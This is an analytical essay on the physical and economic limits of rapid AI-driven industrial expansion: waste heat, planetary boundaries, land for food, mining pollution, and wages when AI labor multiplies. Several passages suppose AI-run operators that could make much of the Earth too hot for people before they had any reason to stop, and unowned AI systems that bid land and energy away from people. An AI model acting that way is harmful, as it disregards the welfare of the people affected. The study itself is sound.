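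Power plants also release waste heat while generating electricity. A heat engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*h is the temperature of its hot side and *T*c is the temperature of the surroundings that cool it, both in kelvins (degrees Celsius above absolute zero). Real plants fall short of this limit. A typical nuclear plant adds about three watts of heat to the environment for every watt of electricity it generates, including the heat released when the electricity is used.

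Carbon dioxide warms the Earth by slowing the escape of heat that came from the Sun, and it keeps doing so for centuries after someone burns the fuel. Waste heat stops when the machines stop, but switching to clean power doesn't get rid of it, because a fusion plant gives off heat even though it emits no carbon dioxide. Waste heat is a tiny part of today's warming. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) estimates that the greenhouse gases people have emitted add about 2.7 watts per square meter, compared with 0.04 from human energy use.

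### From watts to degrees

Balbi and Lingam assume that the Earth settles at the temperature where it radiates as much energy as it receives:

*S*(1 − *A*)/4 + *Q* = *τσT*⁴.

*S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square meter. *A* is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight that the planet reflects, which is about 0.3. The 4 is there because the Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. *Q* is the heat that machines add per square meter, *T* is the surface temperature, *σ* is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and *τ* is the share of the surface's radiation that effectively gets out through the atmosphere. If *T*₀ is the temperature without machines and Δ*T* is the warming they cause, then

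Δ*T*/*T*₀ = (1 + 4*Q*/((1 − *A*)*S*))^(1/4) − 1.

The greenhouse term *τ* cancels out. With *T*₀ at 288 kelvins (K), or 15 °C, each added watt per square meter causes about 0.3 K of warming at first. The table starts with energy use from sources other than sunlight at today's 0.04 watts per square meter, then doubles it.

| Doublings | Heat, watts per square meter | Total power, terawatts | Warming | Years at 1 percent growth |
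|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.01 K | 0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 650 | 0.4 K | 350 |
| 8 | 10 | 5,200 | 3 K | 560 |
| 9 | 20 | 10,000 | 6 K | 630 |
| 10 | 41 | 21,000 | 12 K | 700 |
| 12 | 164 | 84,000 | 40 K | 840 |

If energy use doubled every year, warming from waste heat would rise from 3 K to 12 K in two years instead of 140, so a government that waited for clear signs of waste heat in the climate record would have very little time left to act.

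Balbi and Lingam take several warming thresholds from earlier research. A rapid temperature rise of about 6 K might be enough to cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. With a rise of 12 K, heat stress could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for people. With a rise of about 42 K, so much water vapor would reach the upper atmosphere that the Earth could gradually lose its oceans to space.

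### Feedbacks and the ocean

The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as melting ice and the extra water vapor in warmer air, and Balbi and Lingam say it therefore probably underestimates warming. Research on carbon dioxide gives an idea of the size of the error. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square meter and eventually warms the Earth by 3 K. That is about 0.8 K per watt, roughly two and a half times what the formula gives. But because energy use is doubling repeatedly, even an error that large means reaching each danger mark only a little more than one doubling sooner.

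Balbi and Lingam also compared the formula with climate simulations that Flanner published in 2009. For 1.2 watts per square meter over the continental United States and western Europe, the formula gives 0.36 K of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The similar results are reassuring, but the comparison is imperfect because the formula describes the whole planet, and heat released over one region spreads to others. Averages also don't show local heating. Waste heat already warms large, dense cities noticeably, and people living near heavy industry would feel it long before the global average rose much.

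The formula also assumes that the planet has finished warming, whereas in reality the ocean takes up heat and delays the process. If *C* is the heat needed to warm the climate system by one kelvin, λ is the extra heat the Earth radiates for each kelvin of warming, and *Q* grows at a continuous rate *g*, the delay is

ln(1 + *gC*/λ)/*g*.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives *C* as 4.76 × 10²³ joules, about the heat needed to warm the top 300 meters of the ocean by one kelvin. With λ at 3.3 watts per square meter, *C*/λ is about nine years, so the ocean would delay the warming by about nine years at 1 percent growth and three years at one-year doublings. Even if the entire ocean mixed at once, the delay at one-year doublings would be only about six years. Water carries heat downward slowly, so three years is probably an overestimate for a fast expansion.

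Accounting for both feedbacks and the ocean would make the danger marks arrive about 70 years earlier than in the table at 1 percent growth, but almost three years later with a doubling every year.

### Solar panels, and what else could supply the power

Solar power adds much less heat, since most of the sunlight that panels catch would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat mainly because they are darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam's formula for this is

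*Q*s = (*S*/4) *f* (*A* − *A*p),

where *f* is the fraction of the Earth's surface under panels and *A*p is the albedo of the panels. Suppose panels with an albedo of 0.1 cover 5 percent of the Earth, or about a sixth of all land. They add 3.4 watts per square meter, which warms the planet by about 1 K. If they turn a fifth of the light they absorb into electricity, they deliver about 3.1 watts, so each watt of electricity comes with about 1.1 watts of added heat. That is better than a nuclear plant's three watts, but Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, go too far when they call solar power thermodynamically safe. (The example is rough, because the albedo of 0.3 includes clouds. Panels over dark forest would add little heat, while panels over pale desert would add more.)

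On the same assumptions, covering all land with solar panels would warm the Earth by about 6 K. People would have lost their farmland long before then, so land is the more urgent limit for a solar-powered industry. Binder estimates that these panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts, too little to supply the power in the last three rows of the table.

Fossil fuels could not power industry long enough for its waste heat to cause severe warming. After eight doublings, industry would use about 164,000 exajoules a year. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that all remaining coal, oil and gas contain about 640,000 exajoules, which would last about four years at that rate. The carbon dioxide from burning them would be disastrous well before the waste heat was. By the paper's estimate, the uranium supply would last less than two weeks if used as today's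 reactors use it. Severe heating from non-solar power would therefore require fusion, or reactors that run on uranium from seawater and use nearly all of it, to work on an enormous scale.

### Freitas's limit on machines that copy themselves

In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1999) set a ceiling of about 1,000 terawatts on the heat that all machinery on Earth could safely give off, or about 100 kilowatts each for ten billion people. He called this fairly liberal, and noted climatologists' speculation that about twice as much heat might melt the polar ice caps. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives about 0.6 K of warming for 1,000 terawatts, or perhaps 1.5 K with feedbacks, so his ceiling looks reasonable if the aim is to keep the climate close to what it is now.

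Sunshades in orbit might raise this limit somewhat. Freitas thought they couldn't, because they would devastate photosynthesis, but that seems too strong for small amounts of heat. Blocking about 4 percent of sunlight would offset the heat from eight doublings, and crops might cope with that. Each further doubling would require twice as much shade. The sunshades would have to block 17 percent of sunlight after ten doublings and 69 percent after twelve, and blocking 69 percent would itself starve people.

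Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, applied the same physics to microscopic robots that turn living things into copies of themselves. He assumed that building each kilogram of robots would release about 100 million joules of heat. Converting all the world's living matter would release about 5 × 10²³ joules, and the faster the robots worked, the hotter the Earth would get. The conversion would take about 20 months if warming were kept to about 4 K, but could take about 12 days if the surface reached 100 °C.

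His formula ignores the greenhouse effect and reflected sunlight, though that makes only a modest difference. The 20-month case implies nearly 10,000 terawatts, for which Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 5 to 6 K. Freitas concluded that defenders watching for heat would have time to respond. Peter McCluskey replied that the robots could disable living things first and digest most of them later, which might let the destruction spread about ten times as fast for the same heat. McCluskey is right that the heat limit applies to completing the destruction and is little guide to how soon people would be in danger. The same is true of ordinary industry, which could take over farmland without giving off much heat.

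### A countdown of six and a half years

Zhu and Zhu argue that heat, more than data or money, will become the main bottleneck on AI. Their first paper gives no figure for how much heat the planet can take. In the second, they propose AI's heat as a tenth planetary boundary, added to the nine limits Earth-system scientists have proposed, and warn that the world will cross a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years.

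They get this number by assuming the Earth can warm another 0.3 °C before it reaches 1.5 °C above preindustrial temperatures. Multiplying that 0.3 °C by their figure for heat capacity gives a buffer of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. They then divide the buffer by the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it radiates, which they put at 1.36 watts per square meter, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year.

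Greenhouse gases cause most of the imbalance. Waste heat from all human activity, at 0.04 watts per square meter, would take about 220 years to fill the same buffer. Heat from the world's data centers, at the 2025 rate, would take about 80,000 years. Data center heat is less than a ten-thousandth of the imbalance, although including losses at power plants might triple that heat.

Zhu and Zhu concede that carbon emissions are the main driver and that AI's heat is currently minor. Yet their equation for the future mistakenly treats the whole imbalance as waste heat from people and AI. This leads them to suggest that unchecked AI growth could cut the countdown to four or five years. AI would have to give off an average of about 200 terawatts of waste heat to cut it to five years, or about 430 to cut it to four. Even the lower figure is more than ten times all the energy people use now.

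The countdown is therefore a rough warning about ordinary climate change, and even for that it seems too short. It implies warming of nearly half a degree per decade, well above the pace of recent decades, and 1.5 °C is a policy target with no known abrupt change just beyond it. Data centers affect the climate today mostly through the carbon dioxide from the fuel that powers them.

Nachtrieb and Smith make a different mistake with similar results. They take a growth rate of 15 percent a year, roughly that of data centers' electricity use, and apply it to the 633 exajoules of energy that the whole world uses. They calculate that waste heat would then bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C, which they call the Kelvin Limit, in 67 years. Starting from data centers alone adds nearly 40 years. They also leave the greenhouse effect out of the Earth's starting temperature, and correcting that takes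 about five years off. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before it reached 100 °C. At 15 percent growth, the world would pass 12 K of warming in about 46 years. But there is little reason to think the energy use of steel mills and trucks will start growing as fast as that of data centers unless something like Binder's automated industry arrives.

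### Boiling the oceans

A review in The Spectator describes a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour and the oceans boil. Yudkowsky made the same point on a podcast, saying that if fusion plants and computing centers expand unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense", according to *Forget woke chatbots*, a news article about the interview.

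By Balbi and Lingam's formula, holding the surface at 100 °C would take about 430 watts of waste heat per square meter. Over the whole Earth, that is 220,000 terawatts, or about 11,000 times present energy use, which would take a little over 13 doublings to reach. The true figure may be much lower, because water vapor from a hot ocean would also trap heat.

Boiling the oceans away would be far harder. They hold about 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, and heating all of it to 100 °C and turning it to steam would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, not counting heat lost to space in the meantime. Doing that within a year would take more than five million times today's energy use. If fusion worked, seawater could supply enough fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that its deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, holds over 4,000 times the energy needed to boil the oceans away.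 Burning all the remaining fossil fuel would release only enough heat to warm the whole ocean by about a tenth of a degree.

Machines would work less well on a planet at 100 °C. A power plant with a hot side at 600 K can turn at most 52 percent of its heat into work when its surroundings are at 15 °C, but only 38 percent when they are at 100 °C. Silicon solar panels would lose about a third of their output, and today's chips would need refrigeration to survive. The theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information is proportional to absolute temperature, so it would be 30 percent higher. This hardly matters yet, because Zhu and Zhu put present chips about 100,000 times above that minimum. Freitas's molecular machines would also make more errors. He cites a tiny force sensor that gives a wrong reading 0.2 percent of the time at 300 K and 3 percent of the time at 500 K.

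These losses give an AI-run industry its own reasons not to boil the oceans. One operator's heat would harm every other operator's machines, so peaceful AI systems would have reason to negotiate over heat. An operator in a great hurry might still accept the losses if building on Earth were much faster than moving into space.

But the machines would lose little efficiency at temperatures that people couldn't bear. With 12 K of warming, the same power plant's maximum efficiency would fall only from 52 to 50 percent. If operators limited their heat only to protect their equipment, they could make much of the Earth too hot for people before they had any reason to stop.

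## How much land, water and living nature people need

Solar-powered industry would take over farmland long before it overheated the Earth. How soon people ran short of land, water and living nature would depend on how much of each they need. In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed the planetary-boundaries framework, the best-known attempt to set limits on industrial disturbance. It covers nine processes: climate change, damage to living nature ("biosphere integrity"), land clearing, changes to fresh water, the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus from fertilizer, ocean acidification, fine particles in the air, ozone thinning, and "novel entities" such as plastics and synthetic chemicals.

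For each process, scientists choose one or two things they can measure, called control variables, and usually set two limits. The planetary boundary marks the end of the safe range, and the high-risk line marks where severe and perhaps irreversible damage becomes likely. Scientists compare current conditions with those of the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly stable climate in which people took up farming. For carbon dioxide in the air, for example, the pre-industrial level was about 280 parts per million, the boundary is 350, and the high-risk line is 450. According to *Sounding the Alarm*, an article on health and environmental change, the boundaries sit well short of the points where scientists expect critical changes, but nobody knows how large that safety margin is.

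Katherine Richardson and colleagues assessed all nine processes in 2023 and found that people had crossed six boundaries. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) now publishes a yearly update. PIK's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) added ocean acidification as the seventh and gave these values, among others:

| Process | Control variable | Boundary | High-risk line | 2025 value |
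|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide, parts per million | 350 | 450 | 423 |
| Biosphere integrity | Plant growth taken by people, as a share of preindustrial growth | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Land | Forest left, as a share of original forest | 75% | 54% | 59% |
| Fresh water | Share of land with disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
| Nitrogen | Millions of tons fixed for farming each year | 62 | 82 | 165 |

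PIK's *Planetary Health Check 2026* again finds that seven of the nine planetary boundaries have been crossed and that pressure is rising on all seven. Only the ozone layer and the global measure of airborne particles have improved over the past decade. Climate, biosphere integrity, fertilizer and novel entities are in the high-risk zone, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026).

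### Why the limits are disputed

Some of the readings change because scientists revise their methods. Globaia's *A Living Planet* (2026), a companion site to the new assessment, puts remaining forest at 64 percent, five percentage points higher than a year earlier. Forests can't have recovered that quickly. The same site puts people's share of plant growth at 21 percent, while *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* (2026), a report in the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling, gives about a quarter. Another companion site, Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026), warns that each edition rescales the readings with its own definitions.

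Ocean acidification is a good example. Its control variable measures how easily sea creatures can build shells, so a lower value is worse. In 2025 the value was 2.84. PIK declared the boundary crossed in the same edition in which it raised the boundary to 2.86, after revising its estimate of the preindustrial ocean. The ocean is certainly becoming more acidic, but it would still have been within the safe range under Richardson's boundary of about 2.75, so the date of the crossing means little.

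A more basic objection is that several global limits add up local problems. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a ton has much the same effect wherever someone emits it. But excess fertilizer kills fish in the Gulf of Mexico while many African farmers have too little, so a world total describes neither place well. Particles in the air are within the global boundary, yet South Asia exceeds a proposed regional limit, which could affect the monsoon.

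The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, called the framework a misleading guide to policy in *Planetary Boundaries*. In *Beyond Planetary Boundaries*, Shellenberger, Nordhaus and Blomqvist (2012) argued that any single number is partly arbitrary because it reflects the outcomes somebody prefers. This is a strong criticism of the forest limit, since nothing in particular happens at 75 percent, but a weaker one of the carbon dioxide limit, which physics at least connects to a temperature.

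The limits for fresh water and wildlife have been especially hard to defend. The earlier water limit was 4,000 cubic kilometers of consumption a year, and *The measurement of water scarcity* describes a dispute over whether people had already reached it. Scientists now use the share of land with disturbed rivers and soil moisture instead. One proposed limit for wildlife was between 30 and 90 percent of the original number of plants and animals. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* notes that much of the land has already fallen below 90 percent, though most ecosystems still function. Either the damage is delayed or the 90 percent limit is too cautious.

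Ruth DeFries, an environmental scientist, objects to hard global limits that ignore people's ability to adapt, according to Carbon Brief's *Safe and just climate boundary has already been breached says contested study*. Defenders of the planetary boundaries framework say they are often criticized for claims they never made. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the planetary boundaries framework* (2017) makes this complaint about a critique by José Montoya and colleagues. The defenders have a point, because the original 2009 proposal said that some of the nine processes had no known global threshold. But they also invite the misunderstanding, as when Niklas Kitzmann, lead editor of the 2026 assessment, compared the Earth to a patient whose blood test would send them straight to intensive care, according to Live Science's *'We're rapidly running out of time'* (2026).

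### Survival and comfort

Crossing a planetary boundary raises the risk of large changes but doesn't mean that a catastrophe follows at once, as Miljö & Utveckling reports from the 2026 assessment. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* makes the stronger claim that crossing the boundaries could have irreversible consequences for human survival. The way scientists choose the limits only weakly supports that claim. A 2026 proposal for a tenth boundary, covering ice, snow and frozen ground, puts each limit at the edge of the Holocene range. Sea ice now covers 16.5 million square kilometers, below the proposed minimum of 19.8 million. That is good evidence that the planet is leaving Holocene conditions, but people lived through ice ages long before the Holocene, in small numbers and without farms. Staying within the Holocene range therefore matters much more for feeding eight billion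 people than for keeping the species alive.

People have also lived longer while crossing these boundaries. Average life expectancy has risen from under 50 years in 1950 to about 73, partly because of the fertilizer that put nitrogen far over its limit. The damage could still harm people later. Land and oceans have absorbed about half of the carbon dioxide people have emitted, and without this absorption the air would now hold around 570 parts per million instead of 426. But leaving aside the effects of clearing land, the amount the land absorbs has been roughly flat since about 2000.

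The framework has a bigger gap on displacement, because it measures disturbance to the Earth and not who gets to use it. If AI-run firms covered half of the world's cropland with solar panels and everyone else farmed as before, people would starve. But nitrogen use would fall from 165 million tons to about 82 million, at the edge of the high-risk zone, which would count as an improvement under the framework.

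The boundaries also apply to everyone's activities combined. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) recommend that governments align AI development with planetary boundaries. Governments would then have to decide how much of each limit to allot to AI, because the framework doesn't specify a share. It shows that farming and fossil fuels have already used up most of the limits, which leaves little room for another large user.

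### A budget for one person

Farmers use about 16 million square kilometers of cropland and 32 million of pasture, or roughly 12 and 25 percent of the world's ice-free land. Per person, that is about 2,000 square meters of cropland and 3,900 of pasture. People could be fed on far less. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated in 2018 that a world without animal products would need 76 percent less land for food. *Carrying capacity of U.S. agricultural land* (Peters et al., 2016) compared ten diets and found that they took between 1,300 and 10,800 square meters per person. If everyone ate the diet that needs the least land, and farms everywhere matched American yields, food would take about 8 percent of ice-free land.

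A crude minimum is lower still, at about 220 square meters of land per person. American farmers harvest about 11 tons of maize per hectare, which contains enough energy to give 45 people 2,400 kilocalories a day (an average of 116 watts each) for a year. Nobody could stay healthy on maize alone, and this allows nothing for waste or bad harvests.

Food can also come from electricity. Indoor farms grow crops under lamps, but at best they turn perhaps 1.5 percent of their electricity into food energy. Another method feeds hydrogen, carbon dioxide and ammonia to bacteria, which people can eat as a powder. Dorian Leger and colleagues estimated in 2021 that this method, run on solar power, could yield at least twice as many calories per hectare as any staple crop and over ten times as much protein. The table is based on the assumptions that the bacterial method turns a fifth of its electricity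 into food energy and that a solar farm delivers an average of 11 watts per square meter of site, close to what Mark Bolinger and Greta Bolinger measured at American solar farms in 2022.

| How one person gets enough food energy | Land, square meters | Electricity, watts |
|---|---|---|
| Average farming today | 2,000 cropland, 3,900 pasture | Little |
| American diet that needs the least land | 1,300 | Little |
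| Maize at American yields | 220 | Little |
| Crops under lamps, with solar power | 700 | 7,700 |
| Bacteria fed on hydrogen, with solar power | 50 | 580 |

Indoor farms on solar power would therefore need about three times as much land as the maize field. They make more sense for growing lettuce, or for places with no usable soil, than for feeding the world. Bacterial food looks much better, but supplying all 8.2 billion people would take about 4.8 terawatts of electricity, more than the roughly 3.7 terawatts the world now generates. No population has ever lived on bacterial food, and it contains a lot of nucleic acid, which can cause gout and kidney stones unless manufacturers remove most of it.

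Household water is much easier to replace. Desalinating seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, so supplying 100 liters a day for drinking, cooking and washing would take only 15 watts per person. Farms withdraw about 2,800 cubic kilometers of water a year, and desalinating all of that would use 30 percent of the world's electricity, not counting the energy to pump it inland. Most crops depend on rain, which would be too expensive to replace this way.

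People also need energy for uses such as homes, transport and hospitals. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, 2020) estimated that about 15 gigajoules a year per person would be enough, an average of roughly 485 watts. About 45 square meters of solar farm could supply this. The energy estimate assumes very efficient technology and an unusually equal world.

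The need for living nature is the hardest to quantify, and counting calories misses some of the harm from losing it. Wheat, rice and maize don't need insects to pollinate them, and the loss of all animal pollinators would probably reduce total crop production by less than a tenth. But Matthew Smith and colleagues estimated in 2015 that it would cause about 1.4 million extra deaths a year, mostly because people would eat less fruit and fewer vegetables and nuts.

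### What industry would take

Solar farms that produce 11 watts per square meter could supply all the energy the world uses today from about 1.7 million square kilometers, a little over 1 percent of ice-free land. Ten times as much energy would take 17 million square kilometers, more than all of today's cropland. That area is nearly four times what Binder's figures imply, partly because real solar farms leave gaps between the rows of panels.

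Deserts and other barren land cover roughly 20 million square kilometers. Industry could grow more than tenfold there without using farmland, although that is fewer than four doublings. It might take farmland before then, since fields are flat and usually have roads and power lines nearby. Elnaz Adeh and colleagues found in *Solar PV Power Potential is Greatest Over Croplands* (2019) that solar panels also tend to work well in the mild conditions that suit crops. Some crops can grow between or beneath panels, but land would be shared this way only if somebody still wanted the crops.

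Factories need less land than their power supply does. The planned Abu Dhabi campus would use about 190 watts per square meter. Running it on solar power would take about 17 times its area in solar farms at average American output, perhaps somewhat less in a sunnier place. If an industry using ten times as much energy as the world does today cooled itself entirely by evaporating fresh water, it would use about 2,500 cubic kilometers a year, nearly as much as farms withdraw now. It could use seawater or air cooling instead, as some data centers already do.

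Mines occupy about 100,000 square kilometers, less than a tenth of a percent of ice-free land, according to a 2022 satellite mapping by Victor Maus and colleagues. Producing a ton of copper from ore that is half a percent metal leaves nearly 200 tons of tailings, the ground-up rock that remains after processing. Piled 30 meters deep, these tailings cover between four and five square meters. At that ore grade and depth, the copper needed to cover a sixth of all land, or 25 million square kilometers, with Binder's panels would leave about 4,000 square kilometers of tailings. Poorer ore could produce several times more tailings, but they would still cover far less land than the panels.

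The pollution spreads far beyond the mines. *Impacts of metal mining on river systems* (Macklin et al., 2023) estimated that waste from metal mining affects 164,000 square kilometers of floodplain, including more than 65,000 square kilometers of irrigated land. About 23 million people live on these floodplains. The estimates come from a model of how waste moves downstream, so they don't mean that every field there is poisoned.

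### Cadmium in the Jinzu valley

The Kamioka mine in central Japan ruined farmland far downstream. Its zinc ore contained cadmium, a toxic metal. Workers ground the ore to separate the zinc, and fine waste washed into the Jinzu River. Farmers flooded their paddies with river water, and the particles settled in the soil. Cadmium stays mostly bound to sulfur while a paddy is flooded, but farmers drain their fields before harvest. Once air gets into the soil, the cadmium dissolves and the rice takes it up.

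People who ate the rice and drank the water suffered kidney damage, and their bones softened until they broke easily. Most of the victims were older women. Local people called the disease *itai-itai*, "it hurts, it hurts". In 1968, decades after the first cases, the Japanese government accepted that cadmium from the mine caused the disease. It has recognized about 200 patients. Residents sued the mine's operator, Mitsui, and won in 1971 and again on appeal the next year.

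Officials found unsafe cadmium levels in rice from about 1,500 hectares of paddies. Between 1979 and 2012, crews restored about 860 hectares, mostly by covering the contaminated soil with clean soil. Much of the rest went to other uses. The work cost about 40 billion yen, which is more than half a million dollars a hectare at 2012 exchange rates. Technology could replace the lost farmland, but only in a rich country after a court victory, and it took 33 years. An industry that doubled every three years would grow about 2,000-fold over the same period.

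Preventing the damage would have been much easier. After the lawsuit, Mitsui let residents inspect the mine with their own scientists and reduced the cadmium in the river to nearly natural levels. The company had no use for the valley's rice, but it could have produced zinc without ruining the paddies.

### What would run out first

Clean water and soil near mines would probably be lost first, because mining at today's scale has already ruined them in some places. A household can replace its water with a pipe and a few watts of electricity, but it is much harder for a farmer to deal with soil contaminated by cadmium.

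If industry kept growing on solar power, farmland would run short first worldwide, since food takes far more land than anything else people need. People could give up most pasture and meat before they went hungry. After that, they would need food made from bacteria or something similar, and the factories to make it would have to be running before the fields were gone. Money could not bring back extinct species, and a stable climate would be very hard to restore.

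Yet an industry large enough to take all the farmland could also feed everyone. Solar farms on all of today's cropland would deliver about 175 terawatts, and making bacterial food for 8.2 billion people would use less than 3 percent of that. People would starve only if nobody had built the food factories in time, or if those who had lost their fields could not afford the food.

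## Losing land, power and food through rising prices

People can lose their fields because someone else will pay more for the land, even if nobody pollutes or steals it. Suppose a landlord rents land to vegetable growers, and a solar company offers him more. When the lease ends, he takes the offer, and the growers need another field. If solar companies want all the other fields too, the growers have to pay as much as the companies would.

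Economists treat harm from rising prices differently from pollution. If a mine poisons a field, the world has less food and nobody receives what the farmer lost. If a solar company bids up rents, tenants pay more, but landowners receive exactly that much more. Economists call this price effect a pecuniary externality, though it isn't an externality in the strict sense. They usually see no reason to prevent it, because prices direct land to whoever can earn the most from it. In theory, competitive markets then reach an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. But an outcome can be efficient while people starve, if feeding them would take anything from someone else.

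Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, argue that the price effects of AI are inefficient even by the usual standard. If people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, they would have insured themselves against machines lowering their wages. That insurance could not have existed, because it would have had to be sold before anyone thought of AI. Payments from winners to losers would serve the same purpose.

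### A family and a solar farm

An average American solar farm delivers roughly 960,000 kilowatt-hours per hectare each year. If panels and upkeep cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, every cent above that price that AI companies will pay for electricity lets a solar company offer about $9,600 more per hectare in annual rent. American farmers now pay around $400 a year to rent a hectare of cropland. Solar companies don't have to offer anything near the most they could afford today, because there is far more suitable land than they want. If they wanted all of it, competition would push rents up to that maximum.

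At the world average, growing food for a family of four takes 0.8 hectares of cropland, and the family pays the rent on that land through grocery prices. The table shows how much money three such families would have left if each earned $40,000 a year and spent $25,000 on everything except that rent.

| Price AI companies pay for power | Rent per hectare | Family with no land | Family with 0.8 hectares | Family with 4 hectares |
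|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's farm rent | $400 | $14,680 | $15,000 | $16,280 |
| 3 cents per kilowatt-hour | $9,600 | $7,320 | $15,000 | $45,720 |
| 4 cents | $19,200 | −$360 | $15,000 | $76,440 |
| 5 cents | $28,800 | −$8,040 | $15,000 | $107,160 |

The bids that ruin the first family also make the third one rich. Shares in a company that owned land would protect a family similarly. Shares in a company that rented all its sites might not, because competition for sites would pass most of the gain to landowners.

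The table assumes that wages hold steady. If all three families lost their jobs when power cost 5 cents, the one with four hectares would still have $67,160, but the one with 0.8 hectares would be $25,000 short. A plot just big enough to feed a family protects them from rising rents but not from losing their wages.

The first family wouldn't have to starve if it could buy the bacterial food described earlier. Making enough for four people takes about 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $1,000 at 5 cents each, plus the cost of running the factory.

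### Wages when machines can do the work

Korinek and Stiglitz use a simple model in which output depends on capital and on total labor, and machine workers are perfect substitutes for people:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*).

Competition sets the wage at what one more worker adds to output. If machine workers arrive faster than new capital, such as buildings and tools, each worker adds less, and owners of capital gain exactly what labor loses. People eventually build more capital, and in the simplest case wages recover. But the supply of land is fixed, so if production needs land, real wages fall and landowners collect the gains. Even if wages don't fall, workers may have to live farther from their jobs as richer people take the best locations.

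AI systems that nobody owned would also compete with people as buyers. Korinek and Stiglitz expect them to buy mainly things like silicon at first, so people would benefit from cheap goods. Later, as the systems multiplied, they would bid up land and energy until ordinary people could no longer afford enough of either. The population might shrink without anyone starving, if couples decided they couldn't afford children.

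Matthew Barnett takes this argument further in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in 2025. He writes output as

*Y* = *A* *L*^*a* *K*^*b* *W*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

*A* is productivity, *W* is land, and *L* counts both people and the AI systems that can replace them. Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. If *L* grew a thousandfold and nothing else changed, wages would fall by 94 percent. If capital also grew a thousandfold, wages would fall by half, and doubling productivity would restore them.

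That makes the shortage of land look mild, but these wages are measured in goods of every kind, including those that machines make cheaply. The rent on a unit of land is *cY*/*W* and the wage is *aY*/*L*, so the amount of land a worker's wage can rent is

(*a*/*c*)(*W*/*L*).

Productivity and capital both cancel out, so if *L* grows a thousandfold, a wage rents a thousandth as much land, however productive the economy becomes. Technology can then keep workers fed only by producing food on less land. Bacterial food needs about a fortieth of the cropland that the average diet does, which would help a great deal but wouldn't offset a thousandfold increase. This result assumes that land always earns the same share of output. Workers would do worse if that share rose and better if industry learned to use less land.

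In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because the workforce shrinks until wages recover. With AI workers, they can, because AI systems can keep working as long as their earnings cover hardware and electricity. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. Comparative advantage might keep people employed, but it doesn't guarantee that they could live on the pay.

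His long-run case is stronger than his forecast for 2045. He argues that innovation must eventually slow, because productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. That is surely impossible, but it doesn't show that innovation will slow in the next two decades. A collapse by 2045 would more likely come from AI systems multiplying faster than the factories and other equipment they work with. If robots could double the stock of factories every year or two, as Binder calculates, that imbalance might not last long.

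Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that wages would settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If the computing power needed to do an hour of your job could earn $3 elsewhere, you would earn about $3 for that hour. Average wages in this model stay above their pre-AGI level. But the model has no fixed supply of land to limit output, which grows in proportion to computing power and labor, so it can't show whether people could afford food.

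Wages might also rise before they fell. Binder expects investors in an early robot boom to compete for construction workers as they bid up the prices of physical goods. Idle factories would restart and might employ more people while the boom lasted. Pensioners on fixed incomes would face higher prices with no rise in income.

### Horses after the engine

Britain had about 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924, according to Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed employed, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Their feed had taken up roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, and farmers gradually switched most of that land to producing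 food for people.

This is close to what Barnett predicts for human workers, but horses never owned the land that fed them, and farmers decided how many to breed. People can live on rent or dividends, and they can vote for candidates who promise to tax landowners. The comparison fits best for people who own nothing and whose votes no longer count. The number of horses partly recovered once people began keeping them mostly for pleasure, and Americans have more than six million today.

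### Electricity in the eastern United States

AI companies already compete with households for electricity. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price of keeping one megawatt available for one day rose from $28.92 for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year, and has been between $325 and $334 in the three auctions since. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the source of these figures, estimates that the latest price would have been $554.72 without a temporary cap.

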